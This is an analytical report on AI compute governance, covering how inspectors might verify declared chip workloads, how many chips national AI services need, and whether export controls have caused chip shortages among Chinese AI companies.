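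Power is a poor guide to how much work the chips have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, even within one number format. In the worst case, power readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) This worst-case figure fell to 0.059 when inspectors could re-run the declared work under the observed conditions and the operator faced further restrictions.

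If that lower figure held for the 431,000 H100s, the operator could hide about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is less than half the compute of one of the largest training runs, but 200 times the draft treaty's ceiling. The experiments suggest that inspectors could probably notice a whole site switching from serving to training, but would probably miss a small share of a large fleet doing the same.

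These experiments also leave out reinforcement learning. They tested or simulated only ordinary training and fine-tuning, where the backward pass and the update recur every second or so. A reinforcement learning run that spends most of its time generating text would perform these steps less often, so a detector would have less to find.

Other proposals would record data instead of power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would take timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads produced exactly that traffic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure receipts for each workload, which an operator could add up to show that no run had passed a threshold. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on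 GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests how fast a chip completes set tasks, which gives some indication of how busy it is even if its software isn't trusted.

If doubts remain after all the checks, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch the chips off and confirm they stay off. This is a reliable last resort for a research cluster, but it would cut off the users of a public service.

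### Inference-only chips and slower networks

Governments could avoid some of this monitoring by making the chips worse at training. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development would have to start early.

Nvidia's H20 shows roughly what such hardware could achieve, although it can still train models. Its memory is fast but its arithmetic is slow, so 431,000 H20s could serve at least as many users as the same number of H100s. Their training capacity over 90 days would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 1.3 × 10^27 for the H100s.

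A chip with a finished model's parameters permanently fixed in its circuits could not train that model, but the operator would have to replace the chip whenever the model changed. A new design also would not affect chips already in use, and replacing 431,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $13 billion. Inference-only chips could still generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, a step that took 84% of the chip time in the earlier example. Far fewer ordinary chips could then update the model.

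Limits on networking could work with existing chips. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or delay, while only three include re-running declared workloads. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. With H100s, the group would have about 10 trillion bytes of combined memory. That is enough for a very large model, so the group could answer users without using other chips.

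If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, and inspectors allow ten times that traffic to cover questions and overheads, the group could send about 5 million bytes a second. At that speed, sending the 140-gigabyte gradient once would take more than seven hours, so the group could send it fewer than 300 times in 90 days, whereas an ordinary training run exchanges gradients about once a second.

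Under the limit, a group of chips can still train a model on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s reach the draft treaty's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in 23 days and its general ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 230 days. Smaller groups would take longer, but they could not hold the largest models. Image and video services would need faster links than text services, and Scher and Thiergart consider progress in distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification. A networking limit therefore makes it hard to train a very large model from scratch with today's methods, but does little to stop a group from improving an existing model.

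### Private conversations and state secrets

To re-run a public service's work, inspectors need real prompts and answers, which may contain medical details, business plans or classified material. Baker and colleagues point out that some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept. An agreement that required records would conflict with that promise.

Storage would add an estimated 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Under one proposal, the data would stay encrypted in its home country for perhaps a few days, and only a small random sample would be stored. The operator could first give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, and inspectors would use the fingerprints to choose which records to check without seeing their contents. The computation would then be re-run on a guarded cluster that reported little more than a pass or a fail.

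These measures protect users from foreign inspectors more than from their own government, which in a state-run deployment may hold the records itself. Requiring conversations to be kept for verification could give that government a reason, or an excuse, to log what its citizens ask. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting large customers store their own data and submit it on request. That makes sense for a bank that rents a model from a private company, but records from a ministry of the government under inspection are much less independent evidence.

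Physical sensors can reveal secrets even without access to the text of conversations. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters. A state would have good reason to refuse a probe that takes millions of readings a second on every chip, and might more readily accept a site meter that takes two readings a second. Networking limits would expose even less, because inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code or conversations.

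## How much compute does it take to serve a large population?

A limit on a country's chips restricts its public AI services only if those services need more chips than the limit allows. The number they need depends on how much people use them and how fast the chips work:

*chips = users × tokens per user per day ÷ (tokens per chip per hour × 24 × utilisation)*

Utilisation here means the share of the day in which the chips are busy. ChinaTalk's study of Chinese demand assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, or about 220 a second, and that inference chips are busy 55% of the time. It counts a handful of short questions a day as about 1,000 tokens. A billion people using a chatbot this lightly would need:

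*1 billion × 1,000 ÷ (800,000 × 24 × 0.55) = 95,000 H100e*

If each person used 100,000 tokens a day, the service would need 9.5 million H100e, almost half of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Both results depend on a speed of 0.8 million tokens an hour, and measured speeds range from 2.5 to 130 times that.

### Model size, batching and memory

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a larger model needs more arithmetic. Sparse models reduce the arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. At its full 8-bit speed, an H100 could do the arithmetic for 96 million tokens an hour with this model. If the model used all its parameters for each token, the limit would be 5.3 million.

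Real services fall far short of these limits, mostly because the chips also have to read the parameters from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works through the simplest case, a single chip handling short conversations. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write one more token for every request in a batch. Adding requests doesn't slow anyone down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The largest batch for which this holds is:

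*requests = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)*

An H100 running a model with one-byte parameters could process a batch of 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion), or 295, requests as fast as a single request. If it can write 48 tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model, it could write that many for each of 295 users at once, or about 14,000 tokens per second in total. A busy national service can fill its batches, so it needs far fewer chips per user than a small one.

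Long conversations make batches smaller. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results from all the earlier text (the KV cache) and reads them again for every new token. In a common design, a model with 60 layers would need about 246 gigabytes for a million-token conversation, about as much memory as three H100s have. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports needing about 2% as much storage as that design, which would be about 5 gigabytes.

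Operators can also keep the cache between requests, so when a user sends a second message, the chips process only the new text instead of the whole conversation.

Sparse models need especially large batches because the requests in a batch use different experts, and each expert may get only a few of them. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips and pool the requests. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that this works best when fast links connect all the chips, which is one reason Nvidia's racks of 72 chips perform better than servers with eight. Many operators also use separate groups of chips for reading the prompt and writing the answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a third group for images, so that the operator can expand each group independently.

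### Response speed, software and peak hours

An operator can serve more people with the same chips by answering each of them more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports measurements for a chat workload with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. One chip handled 1,905 tokens per second when each user's answer arrived at 100 tokens per second, but only 208 when it arrived at 200. A government that accepted the slower speed could serve this workload with about a ninth as many chips.

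Software makes a large difference too. In the six weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release, better software raised its throughput on the same B200 chips by about 1.7 times, according to Shan and colleagues. On AMD's MI355X, which the initial software supported very badly, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days. An inspector who knew exactly which chips a country had could still be far off in estimating how many people those chips could serve.

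Demand also varies over the day. A service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and in a country with one time zone, most users sleep at the same time. ChinaTalk considers utilisation between 40% and 70% plausible for inference chips. The estimate for a billion light users is 130,000 H100e at 40% utilisation and 74,000 at 70%. Work that can wait, such as summarising documents, could fill the quiet hours. In benchmark results published by Nvidia in September 2025, chips of the H100's generation processed 1,253 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 when all the requests were available in advance, and 556 when they had to answer requests as they arrived.

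### DeepSeek's fleet and newer measurements

DeepSeek has published a full day's figures for its public service, which are better evidence than a benchmark. They cover its V3 and R1 models for 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025 and include requests from its website, its app and other companies' software. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the service took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. It reused stored results for 56% of the input. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives the size of the fleet, which averaged 226.75 servers and peaked at 278, with eight H800s in each. An H800 counts as one H100e, so the throughput was:

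*776 billion tokens ÷ (226.75 × 8 × 24 chip-hours) = 17.8 million tokens per H100e-hour*

This is 22 times ChinaTalk's rate. If we count only the tokens that the chips had to process afresh, the rate is 10 million, still more than 12 times ChinaTalk's.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. The company also reported that a server handled about 73,700 tokens per second when reading input and 14,800 when writing output. At those speeds, the day's input would keep 95 servers busy and the day's output would keep 131 busy, which together match the reported average number of servers. Writing therefore took 58% of the chip time, although output made up 22% of the tokens.

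Outsiders have come close to matching the performance of DeepSeek's own service. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on H100s. That is faster than DeepSeek's service, but the test used 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek's conversations averaged about 5,000 tokens.

The newest measurements differ even more. SemiAnalysis found that a B200 running the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro handled 1,599 tokens per second in the chat test, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports that a B300 running the same model at the same speed per user handled 71,955 tokens per second on agentic coding, in which the model writes and tests software over many steps. The table counts either chip as 2.5 H100e and applies 55% utilisation throughout.

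| Basis | Tokens per H100e-hour | H100e for a billion users at 1,000 tokens a day | At 100,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the demand study | 0.8 million | 95,000 | 9.5 million |
| Nvidia's benchmark, H100 generation, 2025 | 2 million | 38,000 | 3.8 million |
| B200, chat, 2026 | 2.3 million | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| DeepSeek's fleet, 2025 | 17.8 million | 4,250 | 425,000 |
| B300, agentic coding, 2026 | 104 million | 730 | 73,000 |

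(The DeepSeek row is somewhat pessimistic, because its throughput already includes moments when chips in service had nothing to do.)

The B300 is only about 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, so the type of work must explain most of the 45-fold gap between them. A coding agent sends the same long context back to the model at every step, and the chips can reuse nearly all of it. The reused tokens count towards the total but take very little computation.

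The last row therefore doesn't mean that 730 H100e could serve a billion chatbot users. The formula works only if both token figures count the same thing. Suppose a conversation has ten exchanges of 500 tokens each, or 5,000 tokens of text. If each request includes all the earlier exchanges, the service processes 27,500 tokens. Dividing one of these totals by a speed that counts tokens the other way would make the chip estimate wrong by a factor of 5.5.

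A fleet of new chips can also serve about twice as many people as a fleet of H100s with the same H100e total. In Nvidia's 2025 results, its Blackwell Ultra chips answered live requests 5.2 times as fast as chips of the H100's generation, but each counts as only 2.5 H100e.

### OpenAI's users per chip

OpenAI's fleet provides a check against a real service of this size. From OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts, Epoch AI estimated that the fleet had a median of 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. Given the 90% range, the ratio of 1,200 users per H100e could be anywhere from 900 to 1,600.

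At 1,000 tokens per user per day, the formula gives 10,600 users per H100e with ChinaTalk's rate and 235,000 with DeepSeek's. OpenAI's real fleet is therefore 9 to 200 times larger than the formula predicts for light chat use.

Business use explains part of the difference. Other companies' software sent about 8.6 trillion tokens a day through OpenAI's models in October 2025, according to Yang's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. That is 8,600 tokens per user, not counting use of ChatGPT itself. At ChinaTalk's rate, this traffic alone would need about 810,000 H100e, nearly all the compute OpenAI had for serving users. ChatGPT must have needed a large share too, so OpenAI's chips almost certainly process more than 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e.

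A few heavy users can also use more tokens than everyone else combined. 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) puts an everyday question at about 1,000 tokens, a day's work by a coding agent at up to 7 million, and a 90-second AI-made drama episode at 5 to 10 million. If a million out of a billion users ran such an agent all day, they would use up to 7 trillion tokens, or up to seven times as many as everyone else asking one question each. Because of reuse, each of the agents' tokens would take less computing, so their share of the chips would be smaller than their share of the tokens.

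OpenAI also offers larger models than DeepSeek's 2025 ones and keeps spare capacity for busy periods. Nobody outside the company knows how much each factor affects its ratio of 1,200 users per H100e. That ratio is a reasonable guide for a government that wants to match a full commercial service, including coding agents and business customers. A basic text chatbot on an efficient model would need far fewer chips.

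### Chinese demand by type of use

The table divides ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese inference by type of use. The installed figures apply 55% utilisation to each type.

| Use | H100e running continuously | H100e installed |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using models through their own software | 50,000 | 91,000 |
| Government surveillance, military-related and industrial AI | 45,000 | 82,000 |
| Recommending videos and products | 30,000 | 55,000 |
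| 300 million casual users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users, foreign users and video generation | 111,000 | 202,000 |
| Total | 237,000 | 431,000 |

Business use is the largest category. In his study, Corvino started from OpenAI's report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that usage requires at least 41,000 H100e. He added guesses for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones. He considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e possible.

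He is least confident about the government and industrial category. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras, and tracking a person across them may need data-centre chips even if the cameras do the first step themselves. There is almost no public information about military use.

The figure for casual users is inconsistent with the rest of the study. At Corvino's own rate, 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day would need:

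*300 million × 1,000 ÷ (800,000 × 24) = 15,600 H100e*

His figure of 1,000 would be right only if each H100e handled 12.5 million tokens an hour, which is close to what DeepSeek achieved. His claim that one business using a trillion tokens a year needs more compute than tens of millions of casual users has the same problem. That business uses as many tokens as 2.7 million casual users.

Correcting the figure for casual chat would raise total inference by only 6%. But if 12.5 million tokens an hour is also more accurate for businesses, the compute they use would fall from 50,000 H100e to about 3,200. The study's estimate that casual chat takes little of China's compute holds either way, since even 15,600 H100e is less than 7% of the total.

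### How many tokens does China process?

Official national figures suggest much heavier use. China processed 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025, and the daily average rose from about 1 trillion at the start of the year to 100 trillion at the end, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). By March 2026 the daily average had passed 140 trillion, or about 100,000 tokens per person. The heavy-use case in the formula is therefore already realistic as a national average, although much of this use comes from businesses, agents and video generation.

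观察者网 puts China's daily token use in June 2026 at 175 trillion based on official monitoring and 500 trillion by a wider measure. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports only the larger figure and notes that it measures processing, not users. A forecast cited in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) averages 274 trillion a day over the year, which falls between the two.

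Company figures are also hard to reconcile with these totals. Yang reports that ByteDance's Doubao models alone handled more than 120 trillion tokens a day when the official total was 140 trillion. That would leave only about a seventh of the national total for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else, so the company and the government may count tokens differently.

The official totals are incompatible with ChinaTalk's rate. At 0.8 million tokens an hour each, the 237,000 H100e in its study would process 4.6 trillion tokens a day, less than a twentieth of the official figure of 100 trillion for the end of 2025. Processing 100 trillion a day would take 9.5 million H100e, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China.

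DeepSeek's rate gives 425,000 H100e at 55% utilisation, almost exactly the 431,000 in the demand study. The match is partly luck, because the study's total includes about 137,000 H100e for recommendations, surveillance and similar work, much of which may not involve tokens at all. Still, the match indicates that the official totals include large numbers of input tokens and reused context, as DeepSeek's own totals do. At the same rate and utilisation, the two June figures correspond to about 740,000 and 2.1 million H100e.

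Growth in token use is a poor measure of growth in the number of chips needed for inference. In its scenarios for 2026, ChinaTalk assumes that if token use grows fivefold, the chips needed do too. But agents, which TechNode describes as repeatedly reading context and calling tools, add many tokens that take little compute to process, and software also improves. The official daily token total grew 1.75-fold in the first half of 2026, about the same as the gain from six weeks of software work on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gains that fast are unlikely to continue once engineers have fixed the obvious problems with a new model.

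### Services run by the Chinese state

State-run services are still a small part of these totals. China Telecom, one of the country's three big state-owned telephone companies, handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026 (杨, 2026, *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*). That averages about 3.9 trillion a day, 2% of the official national figure for June. Its token volume had grown 15-fold since the start of the year.

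China Telecom disclosed its traffic, 3.9 trillion tokens a day, but not its number of users. At 1,000 tokens per person per day, that traffic would imply 3.9 billion users, so most of it must come from heavier use. At 100,000 tokens each, it would imply 39 million users. Serving this traffic would take about 16,000 H100e at DeepSeek's rate, or 130,000 at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for chat on a B200.

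Local governments are also building capacity. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) describes a data centre in a state-run development zone that completes half of its tasks within six seconds and has a target of 10 trillion tokens a day. Its current capacity of 1.4 trillion would give everyone in China 1,000 tokens a day, or 14 million people 100,000 each. Running continuously, it would need about 3,300 H100e at DeepSeek's rate or 25,000 at the B200 chat rate.

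## Have chip shortages held back AI services in China?

Several Chinese AI companies reported a shortage of computing power in the second half of 2026. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers, DeepSeek limited its free users, and Tencent told investors that its next model might be late. It is harder to tell how much of the shortage comes from export controls, because demand for AI is growing everywhere and the Chinese government has itself discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips.

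### What the companies have reported

| Date (2026) | Company | What happened | Short of chips for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | Z.ai (Zhipu) | New flagship model is late and may slip into 2027 | Training, from now on | Unnamed insiders |
| 26 November | Moonshot | Gap between major models may double to a year | Training, if it loses foreign data centres | Unnamed insiders |
| 18 November | Tencent | Next model may take longer | Training | Earnings call |
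| 15 November | DeepSeek | New limits on free users | Serving | Notices in its app |
| 19 July | Moonshot | No new subscriptions | Serving | Company statement |

Chips are only part of the reason Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One insider partly blamed American developers' better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the insider expected the new US rule on rented compute to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, so the chip shortage in this case is mostly a forecast.

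In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, it would also be much easier to serve than those models. At one byte per parameter, a 750-billion-parameter model fits on 10 H100s, while a 3-trillion-parameter model needs 38.

According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would not appear until mid-2027 if the company lost all its foreign computing power. Cornelißen also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's current model, Kimi K3.

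Tencent's statement carries more weight because its executives made it on the record to investors. President Martin Lau said that advanced compute abroad, whether rented or built, had become less available to Chinese companies, and that this would affect training. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) also reports his view that Chinese-made chips were fully capable of supporting inference. Tencent's capital spending that quarter was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier, so lack of money did not hold it back.

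DeepSeek's limits affect people who use its free app and website. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some users reached a daily quota after less than two hours and that the company cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) quotes a notice to users that, because of insufficient computing power, the service could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. DeepSeek has not published a general policy or said when the limits will end.

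Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July after a sudden rush of users. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* that requests over 48 hours far exceeded the company's projections and brought the service close to capacity, so it reserved all its available computing power for existing subscribers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so each copy needs at least 35 H100s at one byte per parameter. Moonshot promised to add capacity "at full speed" and to reopen subscriptions gradually.

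Alibaba described a similar problem a year earlier. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November 2025 that the company could not install servers as fast as customers' orders were growing.

### Why the shortage shows up in different places

A company can usually move chips between training and serving, so the shortage affects whichever one the company decides to cut back. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training models, serving paying software customers and running its free chat service. Free users bring in no revenue, so it makes sense to limit them first.

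DeepSeek's limits also came during very fast growth, which shows that a company can run short of chips while serving many more people than before. Its V4.1-Flash model handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. That is 8.5 trillion tokens a day, almost 11 times what DeepSeek's entire public service handled on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. At that service's efficiency, the OpenRouter traffic alone would occupy about 20,000 H100e around the clock. The real number is probably lower, since Flash is a lighter model and software has improved.

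Tencent has avoided a shortage of chips for serving its models partly by using efficient models. Chief strategy officer James Mitchell said that Chinese chips already ran its Hy4 flash model efficiently and produced far more tokens than the company had thought possible a year earlier. He also said he had not seen the restrictions harm the cloud business. ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) reports that Tencent's cloud revenue growth had risen to 35%, and that its office agent WorkBuddy had passed 10 million daily users and used more tokens than any other Chinese AI product.

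Tencent also wants to offer an AI assistant to all 1.4 billion users of its messaging app WeChat. The assistant has 30 million daily users so far and runs on a small specialised model. According to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026), the company expects opening it to everyone to cost less per quarter than its chatbot Yuanbao did earlier in the year. Tencent has a reason to reassure its shareholders, and many people who have access to an assistant hardly use it. Still, Tencent could not plan such a launch if it expected to run out of inference chips.

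### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's experience helps explain why Tencent worries about training more than inference. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to its R1 model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

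Training a model places higher demands on hardware and software than running a public service does, because one chip that fails or falls behind can hold up thousands of others. If a chip fails in a public service, the operator can send the affected users to another copy of the model.

Since then, Chinese chips have improved most clearly at inference, if Tencent's account is right. Huawei has also brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960. But Lau expects the domestic supply chain to catch up only "in the long run", and Kimi K3's reported dependence on Nvidia chips abroad suggests that in mid-2026 a leading Chinese developer still preferred Nvidia for its largest model. This doesn't prove that large-scale training on Huawei chips is impossible, since a company that can rent Nvidia chips has little reason to spend months getting Huawei's to work. The November rule gives companies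 a much stronger reason to do so.

### First effects of the November rule

Nvidia halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries after the remote-access rule of 19 November, and it was unclear at first whether the halt was temporary, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). By 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) called it a temporary suspension.

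Banks also suspended $500 million in credit for a data-centre project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). The whole sum would have bought about 28,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case. That is less than 3% of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad, so the loan matters mainly as a sign of how banks see the risk. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero expects financiers and Chinese AI companies to be among the main losers. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), she argues that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

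Operators have started looking for other tenants. The head of Liquid Compute, which publishes the price index, said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the rent for one Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

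The rule can't explain all of this fall. Nvidia had already told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* on 7 November. Most of the rule's effect on rents may also be yet to come, because data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If Chinese tenants then have to leave and rents fall only a little, other customers must have taken their place, which would mean the chips were scarce outside China too.

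### Three possible causes

Rationing alone doesn't show that export controls are responsible, since American companies with far more chips have done it too. OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025 when demand overwhelmed its hardware, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for paying subscribers that August. The November rule can't explain DeepSeek's limits, which began four days before it took effect, or Moonshot's suspension of subscriptions, which came four months before it. The older limits on chip sales could have contributed to both.

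Beijing's own policy is another possible cause. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. These measures guarantee customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors but leave China with less compute in the short term.

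The same question arises with the H200. By early November, Chinese buyers had received about 440,000 fewer H200s than Grunewald had forecast for the year. Those chips would have provided about as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates China uses for all inference. US conditions on the sales probably explain part of the gap, but China imposed the shortage on itself to the extent that its government blocked the purchases.

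Each cause should leave different traces:

| | US export limits | Growing demand everywhere | Beijing's restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the same Nvidia chip | Higher in China | High in both countries | Higher in China |
| Waiting times and user quotas | Worse in China | Similar in both countries | Worse in China |
| Chips that the US has licensed | Sell out | Sell out | Stay unsold |

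The most useful number would be the price of renting a chip inside China. Suppose an H100 cost $3 an hour in Virginia and $5 in Shanghai. Electricity could not explain the difference, because an H100 and its share of the data centre draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs only a few cents to a few tens of cents an hour. Most of the extra $2 would have to come from restricted supply, whether the US or the Chinese government had restricted it. Liquid Compute's index can't settle this, because the price of chips that Chinese customers may no longer rent is a poor guide to what those customers would pay.

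Quotas are harder to compare, since a free service in one country may compete with a paid one in another. An analyst would need to compare similar users, such as subscribers paying the same price, on the same task, such as running a coding agent for an hour. Model size is also a weak guide to a company's chip supply. Moonshot ran out of serving capacity within days of releasing what it called the world's largest open model, and leading American developers rarely publish the sizes of their models.

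A comparison over time may be more practical. If rents rise in China after 17 February while they fall in Southeast Asia, the rule on rented compute is the likely cause. If Moonshot and Z.ai release major models less often while American developers keep to their usual pace, something specific to China is slowing them. However, safeguards against distillation are tightening at the same time, and they would also delay releases.

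### Have the controls worked?

Some supporters of export controls never expected them to stop China from training a few excellent models. Lennart Heim, a co-author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued in 2025 that Chinese models could match American ones while the United States kept a large advantage in how much AI it could deploy. The Kimi K3 episode fits this prediction well. AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) presents it as a sign that Chinese developers struggle to serve a growing number of users at home and abroad. But Kimi K3 is an open model that companies with spare chips can run themselves, so the shortage limits Moonshot's sales more than it limits use of the model.

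Critics see the same models as proof that the controls have failed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had taken away much of Nvidia's Chinese market and spurred its Chinese competitors. He has a commercial interest in saying so. Chinese analysts quoted by Liu and Zhang in the state-run *Global Times* point to technical breakthroughs and strong user adoption from DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3. Tencent's account supports part of the critics' case, because the company claims to serve heavy demand with efficient models on Chinese chips.

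But if Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in building Kimi K3, the model is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware, and instead shows that the controls had a large gap. Distillation from American models complicates the argument in a similar way, because it draws indirectly on American compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could make the chip controls less effective.

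Tencent's statement is also a problem for Heim's side, because it reverses the expected pattern, with training short of chips and inference well supplied. The timing may explain this. While Chinese companies could rent large clusters abroad, they could train there, and the shortages that became public in July and mid-November were in serving. The new rule threatens those clusters, and the warnings since then have been about training. Serving is easier to spread over weaker Chinese chips, so a company that loses its rented Nvidia hardware may find it easier to keep serving its users than to release new models on schedule. This explanation rests on a handful of cases over five months, and one of the companies, Z.ai, had another reason for its delay.

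Efficiency gains alone don't show that the limits have failed. Lau says computing efficiency is doubling every year, but American companies also benefit from better software and still buy all the chips they can get. Tencent has multiplied its spending and still expects to wait longer for its next model, which is fairly good evidence that the limit on advanced chips is holding back training. For inference, the evidence varies by company.

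## Could a limit on compute bind a state that runs its own AI service?

No current limit on chips would stop China from giving every citizen a basic chatbot, because that takes so few chips. But China's whole stock of chips may be too small to give everyone AI agents that work for hours at a time. A government can get more use out of a fixed supply of chips in ways that companies such as Moonshot or Tencent cannot.

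### What each limit could serve

With ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour and chips busy 55% of the time, the serving formula gives about 10.6 million tokens per H100e per day. The table applies this figure to two limits and two estimates of Chinese supply, assuming that every chip serves users.

| Limit or supply | H100e | People served at 1,000 tokens a day | People served at 100,000 tokens a day | Tokens a day for each of a billion people |
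|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft treaty | 16 | 170,000 | 1,700 | 0.2 |
| 12 million TPP, the US threshold for rented chips | 758 | 8 million | 80,000 | 8 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 9.3 billion | 93 million | 9,300 |
| All compute available to China at the end of 2025 | 2.8 million | 30 billion | 300 million | 30,000 |

DeepSeek's own service was 22 times as efficient in 2025. At that efficiency, every figure to the right of the H100e column would be 22 times as large. The 758 H100s could serve 178 million light users, and the 2.8 million H100e could process about 660,000 tokens a day for each of a billion people.

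Whether a limit on compute binds depends more on how much each person uses the service than on how many people use it. China has 1.4 billion people, and giving each of them 1,000 tokens a day takes 133,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's rate. Use per person has no fixed limit. A coding agent that works all day can use 7 million tokens, the same as 7,000 people using 1,000 each. Huawei's output for 2026 could give everyone in China 1,000 tokens a day with 85% of its capacity left over, or it could run 1.3 million of these agents, fewer than one for every thousand people.

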